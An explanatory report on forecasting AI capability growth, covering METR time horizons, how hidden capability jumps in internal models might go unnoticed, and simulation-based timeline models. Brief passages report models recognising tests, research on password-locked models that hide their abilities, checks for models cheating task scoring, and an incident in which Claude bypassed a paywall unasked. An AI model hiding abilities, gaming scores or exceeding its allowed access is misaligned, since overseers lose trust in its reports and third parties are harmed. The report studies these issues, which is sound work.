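ln 20 / ln(3.75 × 3) ≈ 1.24 years, or 15 months

These gains applied to the tasks that each technique suited, so they are not jumps of 8 or 15 months in general ability. Developers have also built the most successful techniques into newer models, which reason before answering and are trained to use tools. This leaves less for outsiders to find, but the gain from a technique can't be measured until someone tries it.

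Getting the most out of a model takes money as well as ingenuity. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, and can therefore do much more with the same model. The figure is rough, but the gap is a real problem for evaluators, because an agent that fails with a small budget might succeed if a company ran thousands of copies and kept the best result.

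Models often recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal abilities that a model does not show in tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore their full ability without the password. But testers must know which ability to look for, and many outside evaluators lack the access needed for fine-tuning.

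### The time between tests

Even a perfect test describes a model only on the day of the test. If progress continues at a steady rate, the time horizon grows between tests by a factor of:

2^(months between tests / doubling time in months)

METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they could grow 3.2-fold between tests six months apart. The table compares this with a slower pace, close to the average since 2019, and with one twice as fast.

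| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 | about 100 |

Without any jump, an agent family with a 10-hour horizon at one test would reach 32 hours at a test six months later. If a jump worth five months of progress happened between the tests, the horizon would reach 83 hours. The testers would certainly notice the difference, but they could not tell from two results whether there had been a jump or the doubling time had fallen to two months. They would also learn of the change up to six months late.

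Reports add a further delay. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and the August report came out a month after the period it covered. If a jump had happened on 16 July and the next report followed the same schedule, the public would have read about it between mid-November and mid-February. System cards fill part of this gap, but companies usually publish them when they release a model.

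Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, including time horizons, results on private benchmarks and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. Using different kinds of indicators is important because testing more often would not help if the tests have saturated, as Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have.

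### What works against concealment

Competition makes a long secret lead difficult. The leading reasoning models of 2024–2026 came from three companies, and none was more than six weeks ahead of the common trend. If a company hides a new ability and its rivals are three months behind, they will soon release something similar, and outsiders will know that the ability is possible. But the six-week figure covers only released models. If all the leading companies withhold their best models for longer, they can stay close to one another while the public falls further behind.

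Revenue is a weaker signal. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. The combined rate rose largely because Anthropic, which had already been growing about tenfold a year, made up more of the total. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter of 2026. METR estimates that the company's models improved at about double the old rate over the same months. Revenue is least useful when the jump is internal, because a model that only staff use earns nothing directly.

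Incidents can expose what internal agents do. Bot Mutiny describes one in which Claude, working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia without anyone asking it to. Axios reports that Anthropic has confirmed the incident. But an incident gives little idea of what else a model can do, and a capable agent that causes no trouble may go unnoticed.

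Staff are a better source, because a large jump would change their daily work. Some of the warnings at Anthropic came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, he urged AI companies to slow down, and his first concern was that AI does more and more of the work of creating its successors. Such statements reach the public quickly but rarely include numbers. An employee who wants to be more specific may have to reveal trade secrets, and outsiders may dismiss vaguer statements as marketing.

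Anthropic's stock market listing led it to make more precise disclosures. It changed its account of the threshold twice in about two weeks, probably because a company that sells shares has to keep its statements to investors accurate. A private company with no plans to list has no such obligation to the public. Filings like these are also meant to warn investors about financial risks rather than to describe a model's abilities.

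Outside evaluators working inside a company can notice things that public data don't show, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is prepared to accept them even if its rivals do not. The terms they work under matter a great deal. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, but the review was based only on the company's internal report. METR's later assessment used far better data but was heavily redacted. Its main conclusion still became public within a week of the end of METR's access, much faster than outsiders could have worked it out from released models.

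Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large AI developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials could learn of a dangerous internal model long before the public does.

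The law does not require companies to disclose a jump. A jump is not in itself an incident, and a company that considers its new model safe can say so without publishing how far above trend it is. Companies could follow Anthropic's proposal and report how much of their research AI performs. Sarma and colleagues think outsiders would get far less reliable figures if they had to infer them from indirect signals. If some figures are too sensitive to publish, companies could give them to auditors or officials in confidence. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. On a related measure from Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the work in September, and Todd extrapolates that it will lead most of the work by mid-2027.

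### Which jumps could stay hidden, and for how long

The delays so far give a rough idea of how long each kind of change could go unnoticed. The times in the table are judgements, made on the assumption that companies keep publishing about as much as they did in 2026.

| Change | Who could miss it | Plausible time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| A jump of a few months' progress in an internal model | The public and most governments | Up to about 7 months |
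| A faster trend, with growing release delays | The public | About a year |
| A faster trend in internal models | The developer | 2 to 3 months or more |
| A hidden ability in a released model | Everyone | Weeks to months |
| A hidden ability in an internal model | Everyone, including the developer | Until someone tries the right method |

Of these, a modest jump in an internal model is the easiest to imagine, because it could go unnoticed without deception or unusual secrecy if the company simply followed its normal schedule for releases and reports. Hidden abilities should surface sooner in released models, since customers, rivals and attackers all try things that the developer did not.

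A jump worth several years of progress would be much harder to hide. Staff would notice within days, the company would have strong reasons to sell the model or use it visibly, and evaluators with access would see its scores. Outsiders would probably see some sign of it within weeks. They could take much longer to estimate its size reliably, and a company at the start of a strong feedback loop might make several more years' worth of progress in that time.

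## Fitting trends to capability data

The simplest way to forecast autonomous agents is to draw a line through past results and extend it. Many forecasters do this with METR's time horizons. But several lines and curves fit the past results about equally well, and they reach the same level of autonomy at dates that are years apart.

### From task results to a trend line

In the first of its procedure's two stages, METR calculates time horizons by timing people on tasks and fitting an S-curve to each agent's results. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours, and uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times. It chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small set of practice tasks, and after the main runs it checks whether the model cheated the scoring in any of them. All this usually takes at least one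 to two weeks.

The second stage plots each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(h) = a + m/d

Here h is the horizon, m is the number of months since some starting date, a is the value at that date and d is the doubling time in months. The right-hand side rises by 1 every d months, which means the horizon doubles. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first stage does not use release dates, so the steady growth is a finding rather than a product of the method.

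METR also tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, both fitted much worse than steady doubling. METR doesn't use a curve that levels off, because growth has not slowed and the early part of such a curve looks just like steady doubling, so small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This choice is sensible, but the fitted line cannot predict a slowdown.

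### The November 2026 results

METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Models did worse where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether a research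 direction was a good choice.

Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so judgment may be following the same trend with a lag, though nobody has measured that lag in months. Epoch AI's evidence has a similar gap, because the three measures on which it found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, a version of WeirdML, but it had only about a year of earlier scores to compare with, which is too little to rule one out.

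### Extending the line from 27 hours

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

months = d × log₂(target / 27)

A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will reach the work-month in about 9 months and the work-year in about 22, or September 2028. If horizons instead double every seven months, as in the longer record, agents will reach the work-month in 18 months and the work-year in 43, or mid-2030.

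There is a reasonable case that the slower pace will return. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and attributed the speed-up to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. Once that training uses a large share of a company's computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. November's doubling time of 3.6 months shows almost no slowdown so far, although METR measured it on different tasks.

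If the slowdown starts a year from now, agents would reach the work-year mark in about 32 months. They would complete 3.3 doublings in the first year at the fast pace, then take 20 months to complete the remaining 2.9. The forecast depends more on how long the fast period lasts than on the exact rate during it.

### Curves that bend upwards

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, one version of the forecast had every doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes d months, n doublings take:

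months = 10 × d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10 × d months. The table applies this to a starting horizon of 27 hours.

| Target | 3.6 months, constant | 3.6 months, shrinking 10% | 7 months, constant | 7 months, shrinking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 9 months | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 17 | 43 | 34 |
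| 100 work-years | 46 months | 27 | 90 | 52 |
| Infinite horizon | never | 36 | never | 70 |

If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the two kinds of curve predict dates only about three weeks apart for reaching a horizon of one work-month. Results over the coming year will therefore provide little evidence about which curve is right, but the choice between them changes the predicted date for a horizon of 100 work-years by more than a year and a half.

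In a June 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* forecast, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the shrinking curve had little empirical support, fitted METR's earlier results poorly, and reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it started. The last point can be checked with the formula. If today's horizon were 27 seconds instead of 27 hours (3,600 times shorter) and the next doubling still took 3.6 months, the work-year would arrive 43 months later on the constant curve but only 13 months later on the shrinking curve.

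Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's developers, accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but still expected faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that could do everything people can would have no meaningful limit on task length, so the curve must bend upwards before such an AI exists. Lifland also thought that an agent able to do year-long tasks might need few new skills to do two-year ones. This is a plausible argument for a bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend should start or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

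Early results counted against the *AI 2027* curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, so horizons would have had to double about every six weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured by early January 2026, and it was about five hours even at the less demanding 50% success rate.

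The longer record fits both gradual acceleration and a single speed-up. METR puts the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes on its January 2026 suite. Getting from there to 27 hours took 8.9 doublings and about 44 months, though the comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks. A constant 3.6 months per doubling would have taken 32 months, and the 10% curve run backwards gives 55. A curve on which each doubling takes 6% less time than the last gives 44, and so does a single switch, a little over halfway through, from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.6. These two trends lead to different forecasts. Starting from 27 hours, the 6% curve reaches a work-year in 19 months and an infinite horizon in five years, while the single switch reaches a work-year in 22 months and the horizon always stays finite.

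Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the same conclusion more carefully. He fitted four statistical models to METR's results. The models predicted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts for the future differed greatly.

### How the tasks and models affect the trend

Even if forecasters agreed on the shape of the curve, they would still have to choose which models to include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the suite, gives three doubling times, depending on the starting year. From a starting horizon of 27 hours, these give very different dates for reaching a horizon of one work-year.

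| Models included | Doubling time | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 40 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 18 |

The trend is fitted to only a few models. For the January version, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, including 11 that had set records. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days. From this uncertainty alone, reaching a time horizon of one work-year would take anywhere from 22 to 33 months if the trend continued.

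The estimated trend also depends on the tasks used. METR's older suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the newer one gave 131 days. For the newer suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which lowered the estimated time horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

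Observers at the time could not have seen the faster trend clearly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By January, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days, partly because of stronger new models and partly the new tasks. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but found no very large jump.

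Long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The number of different long tasks limits precision much more than the number of runs, because an agent usually gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% under the standard model.

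*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower end, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent rate.

Statistical choices also affect estimates more as models approach the limit of the task suite. In a note of March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% while changing older ones less. A 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress, but errors that affect recent models most also distort the trend. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that a model's 80% horizon can also fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit results on short and long tasks separately. Extra successes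 on long tasks flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short ones.

### Three checks on the evidence

METR models a task's difficulty for AI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. They fitted the spline to some families of tasks and tested it on others, where it predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. But the improvement came mainly from GPT-4-era models, and the two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

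Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth so far has been exponential, but they are concerned about what happens on tasks longer than the 30 hours or so that the data cover. There is no reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate with the time a task takes humans. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be almost equally hard for AI, an ordinary improvement could raise the horizon from a week to a month in a single release. If month-long tasks need something that week-long tasks do not, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better. Either would look like a break in progress, and the existing tasks cannot show which to expect.

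METR treats the human task times as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for their uncertainty, the intervals around models' horizons widened by 14%. Counting people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since those people would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. The doubling time barely changed in any of these checks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated more than older models', and the true trend would be steeper than METR's.

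In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 to see whether they could support a forecast that ties ability to training compute. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Companies had not disclosed compute for most closed models, and METR had not measured any of the sample's 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

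Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its suite. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so results from the two versions can't simply be put on the same trend line. Measuring this ratio to within 10% would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's January suite. That share would differ in a wider collection, because Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis. Still, many forecasts that look independent depend on the same few long tasks.

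Errors in the level of the horizon matter less than errors in its growth rate. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the forecast date moves by a fixed d × log₂(factor) months, where d is the doubling time in months. ErnestScribbler's largest systematic error, a factor of 2.3, moves it by about four months at the recent rate. An error in the growth rate moves the date more the further ahead the forecast goes.

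### Which horizon counts as full autonomy

Forecasting a date also requires a threshold for autonomy, and forecasters have not agreed on one. The work-month and the work-year are round numbers, and nobody has shown that an agent able to complete tasks of either length could work unsupervised. Choosing the work-year instead of the work-month moves the forecast date back by 13 months at the fast rate and 25 months at the slow one.

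The required reliability matters as much. With the S-curve's β at 1, an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success adds two doublings, or about seven months at the recent rate. Requiring 99% adds 6.6 doublings, or about two years. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same code, so an agent that can match experienced staff on work that takes those staff a month would arrive another 8 to 15 months later.

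*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues the opposite, that fixed reliability understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, and most may not be able to reach 50% success on month-long ones, so the post compares agents with people at each task length. An agent's horizon is then the length beyond which people do better. If the agent's success rate falls with length no faster than people's, the horizon becomes infinite, which is how a model can get a horizon of more than 800,000 years.

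The number is useless as a task length, and the writer mainly advises against treating horizons at fixed reliability as a direct measure of progress towards human level. On this comparison, agents would match people on software tasks like METR's in early 2026, or in late 2026 if the human group were stronger. Those dates fit fairly well with METR's finding in November that models usually match or beat its human testers on coding. However, the same models designed no useful evaluations, so matching people on such tasks is weak evidence of ability at other work.

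The very long tasks required for the extrapolation may not exist, because METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, and much of a year's office work can also be split up. Timing the tasks that can't be split would be slow. Having two people attempt each of 50 work-year tasks would take 100 years of labour, so forecasts of such horizons will probably have to rely on estimated times.

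### Benchmark horizons and real work

People now often cite METR's graph to argue that AI will soon replace many office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. Critics reply that real work is messier than METR's tasks, but until autumn 2026 they had little data on how much this mattered inside AI companies.

OpenAI and Google have since published figures on how their own staff use AI. Naam got his ratios of 33 and 41 by matching particular models, but he also compared the companies' figures with the best model of 1 September 2026. He had no direct measurement of that model, so he converted its ECI score into a time horizon and got 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

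Much of that larger gap may come from the conversion. In November, METR measured up to 27 hours at *50%* success. If β is still about 1 on the new tasks, that is less than 7 hours at 80%, and the ratios shrink to roughly 34 and 45. Naam discusses the objection that the ECI is a poor basis for the comparison, which has some merit here, but the remaining gap of more than thirtyfold is too large for the index alone to explain.

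Another objection is that METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, while real requests include some that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With β at 1, this makes the measured 80% horizon four times shorter, a sixteenth of the 50% horizon on possible tasks instead of a quarter. If 20% of requests are impossible, an agent can't reach 80% at any length. Impossible requests would lower the 50% horizon much less, so it is a better basis for comparing benchmarks with company data.

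Naam also considers whether Anthropic, which has released no comparable figures, might be far ahead of the two companies that published theirs. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models share the top of Epoch AI's index, so a thirtyfold difference between them in real work seems unlikely. Both models also fell short in Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work, which is consistent with Naam's data.

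How much this gap changes a forecast depends on whether it is stable. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, and has found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in other fields. If real work lags benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, the same milestones arrive about 18 months later at the recent rate, or 35 months later at the slower one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would undermine the extrapolation altogether, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. But his data cover only four months at one company, and staff tend to give better models harder work, which could hide some of the improvement, so they are weak evidence about how fast the gap is changing. They are still good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do unsupervised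 today.

### Telling a jump from a faster trend

If a model is far above the trend line, only later releases can show whether it was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A simple calculation gives the number of releases needed to tell.

Suppose that the old rate was 14 ECI points a year and record-setting models arrive seven times a year, so each normally scores two points more than the last. After a one-off jump, scores continue to rise by two points per model. If the rate has doubled, they rise by four. Each score carries random error, and the width of Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. When a slope is fitted to n models, counting the one that jumped, its standard error in points per model is:

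1.8 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The table shows the chance of detecting a faster trend with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Models after the jump | Months | Rate has doubled | Rate has risen by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 80% | 35% |
| 4 | 7 | 97% | 55% |
| 6 | 10 | over 99% | 91% |

Three more models, or about five months, are enough to detect a doubling four times in five. Detecting a 50% rise takes about six models, or ten months. A single company sets records less often than the whole industry, so detecting a change from its scores alone would take longer. People inside the company have an advantage because unreleased models give them more data points.

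These figures are optimistic because they assume that the forecaster knows the old rate exactly and knows which model started the new period. Someone who tries several starting points and keeps the most striking result will raise many more false alarms. The slope ratios for Mythos Preview show how much the result can change when the break moves by one model. Simulations by Ho and colleagues detected a doubling sooner than the table suggests, but with far more false alarms.

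*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) tested an automatic detector on artificial data. The detector smooths a series of scores, estimates how the scores' growth is changing, and looks for a "jolt", a period in which the acceleration itself increases. In series with little noise, it found 95% of the jolts and raised false alarms in 5% of the series without one. With medium noise the figures were 92% and 8%, and with high noise 85% and 15%.

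The detector is less reliable than those rates suggest when jolts are uncommon. If one series in five contains a jolt, an alarm is right 83% of the time when noise is low but only 59% when it is high. Orban did not find enough suitable data to test the detector on real agents, and METR's record has far fewer points than a typical simulated series would need to estimate such changes well.

Orban's definition is also a poor test for a faster trend. It defines a jolt as a positive third derivative, meaning that acceleration is increasing. Ordinary exponential growth, e^(kt), has a third derivative of k³e^(kt), which is always positive, so a capability that doubles every seven months forever would qualify. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. Doubling times shrink only when the growth rate itself rises, which appears on METR's graph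 as a line that curves upwards.

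## Simulation models and scenarios of AI progress

Unlike extending a trend line, building a simulation model requires a view about what drives AI progress. The modeller writes equations for how computing power, research effort and AI's own contribution combine, then calculates when AI will reach a chosen milestone. These models can include the feedback loop between AI and AI research, but their results often depend on inputs that nobody has measured.

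### From assumptions to a distribution of dates

Monte Carlo simulation handles uncertain inputs by giving each one a range of plausible values. A computer randomly draws a value for each input, solves the equations and records when the milestone arrives. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of runs that reach the milestone by a given date is the model's probability that it will arrive by then.

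A model with only three inputs shows how it works. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to estimate when AI will fully automate coding at an AI company. AI currently makes programmers u times as fast, the extra speed (u − 1) doubles every d months, and coding counts as automated when the speed-up reaches U:

months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses in August 2026 were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speed-up of 20. The extra speed would then have to double 4.25 times, which would take 21 months, until May 2028.

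Suppose a forecaster considers three values equally likely for each input: 1.5, 2 or 3 for the current speed-up, 3.5, 5 or 7 months for the doubling time, and 10, 20 or 32 for the final speed-up. The 27 combinations give results from 8 to 42 months. The median is still 21 months, but four of the results are under a year, so the forecaster should put the chance of a result under a year at about 15%. None of the combinations covers a speed-up that stops growing exponentially, because the equation rules that out.

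### Biological anchors

Early models used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system with the brain's abilities. Her anchors ranged from the computation one brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹.

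Cotra compared this requirement with the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure. Users set the requirement and the growth of each of the three factors, and get a probability for each year. At the growth rates given by Genewein and colleagues, effective compute increases about elevenfold a year, so each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by around 11 months. The anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, so uncertainty about the requirement has a large effect on the date.

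Cotra's report gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In 2022, she moved her own median to about 2040. By January 2026, she was also forecasting from METR's time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives her median time horizon for the end of that year as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In November, Cotra wrote that naively extrapolating Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

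Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement but added the automation of research. Its median was originally 2040. With the same equations but newer data on computing power and algorithms, which both improved faster than Davidson had expected, the median falls to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI Futures Model

The best-known current model comes from the group behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dropped the brain and estimated the requirement from AI's measured abilities. It has three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

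- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Taste is the ability to choose good research directions, pick informative experiments and learn from the results. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of the coding, so the company can run experiments faster until it runs short of chips. AI's taste also improves. The model measures taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher, and each additional standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company's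 average taste rises slowly at first and then faster.

Taste multiplied by the number of experiments gives research effort, which goes into the same kind of feedback equation as before. Better software then raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

Once coding is automated and chips are scarce, further progress depends mainly on research taste. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, so the feedback loop fades unless computing power also grows. In 38% of his runs, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

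The modeller first has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version based this on METR's time horizons. Each forecaster guessed the time horizon that full coding automation requires, then extrapolated the trend until it reached that length. Kokotajlo initially set the requirement at three years of human work at 80% reliability.

The model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* model had. With Lifland's inputs, the gap was about five years. About two of those years came from a smaller modelled effect of AI on research before full coding automation, and about one each from new estimates of the inputs, slower growth in chips and staff, and adding experiment compute as an input. The older model had implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find, and a bug had made it overstate how much early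 AI coders would help. These corrections changed the group's views more than the new evidence from 2025 did, which is a good reason for the independent stress-testing that Sarma and colleagues recommend, on the scale that climate and macroeconomic models receive.

### Why the authors changed the anchor

The forecasts soon shifted back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now expected time horizons to double faster. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one. If time horizons grow exponentially with his new doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

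The time horizon was a poor basis for forecasting because the forecasters knew neither the required horizon nor how horizons would grow to reach it. Assuming constant exponential growth instead of accelerating growth pushed Kokotajlo's December forecast for AC back five years, to 2034.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two more anchors. They preferred the speed-up that AI gives a company's programmers, because it comes closer to describing the milestone. It matters little whether the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of 20 or 32 times, since the difference is less than one doubling of the extra speed. They also expected the extra speed to grow more nearly exponentially than the time horizon. However, the data for this anchor are weak. Anthropic's surveys implied a rise from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but staff may overestimate their gains, and their answers partly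 reflected Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's trend.

The other new anchor was revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Companies report revenue more reliably than staff report productivity, but revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how many chips a company devotes to customers. Nobody knows how much revenue a company would have when it reached full coding automation.

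The three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them. The authors weighted the anchors and then adjusted the results by judgement:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
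| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts are quite close on how soon AC could arrive, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. All three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the assessment that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, whose August distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

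The authors then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

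Only one of the two dates for research taste comes from a calculation that allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Several of the methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so the dates they give could be too late. They also draw on much the same evidence from one company, so if that evidence is misleading, they are probably all wrong.

Taking everything into account, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with moving the forecast earlier but put the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

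### Filtering and its danger

The February 2027 date is the median of the simulation runs that matched the new estimate. All other runs were discarded, and the model and its input ranges stayed the same. This filtering is a legitimate way to learn from evidence because, if the equations are right, runs that match the present are a better guide to the future than runs that don't.

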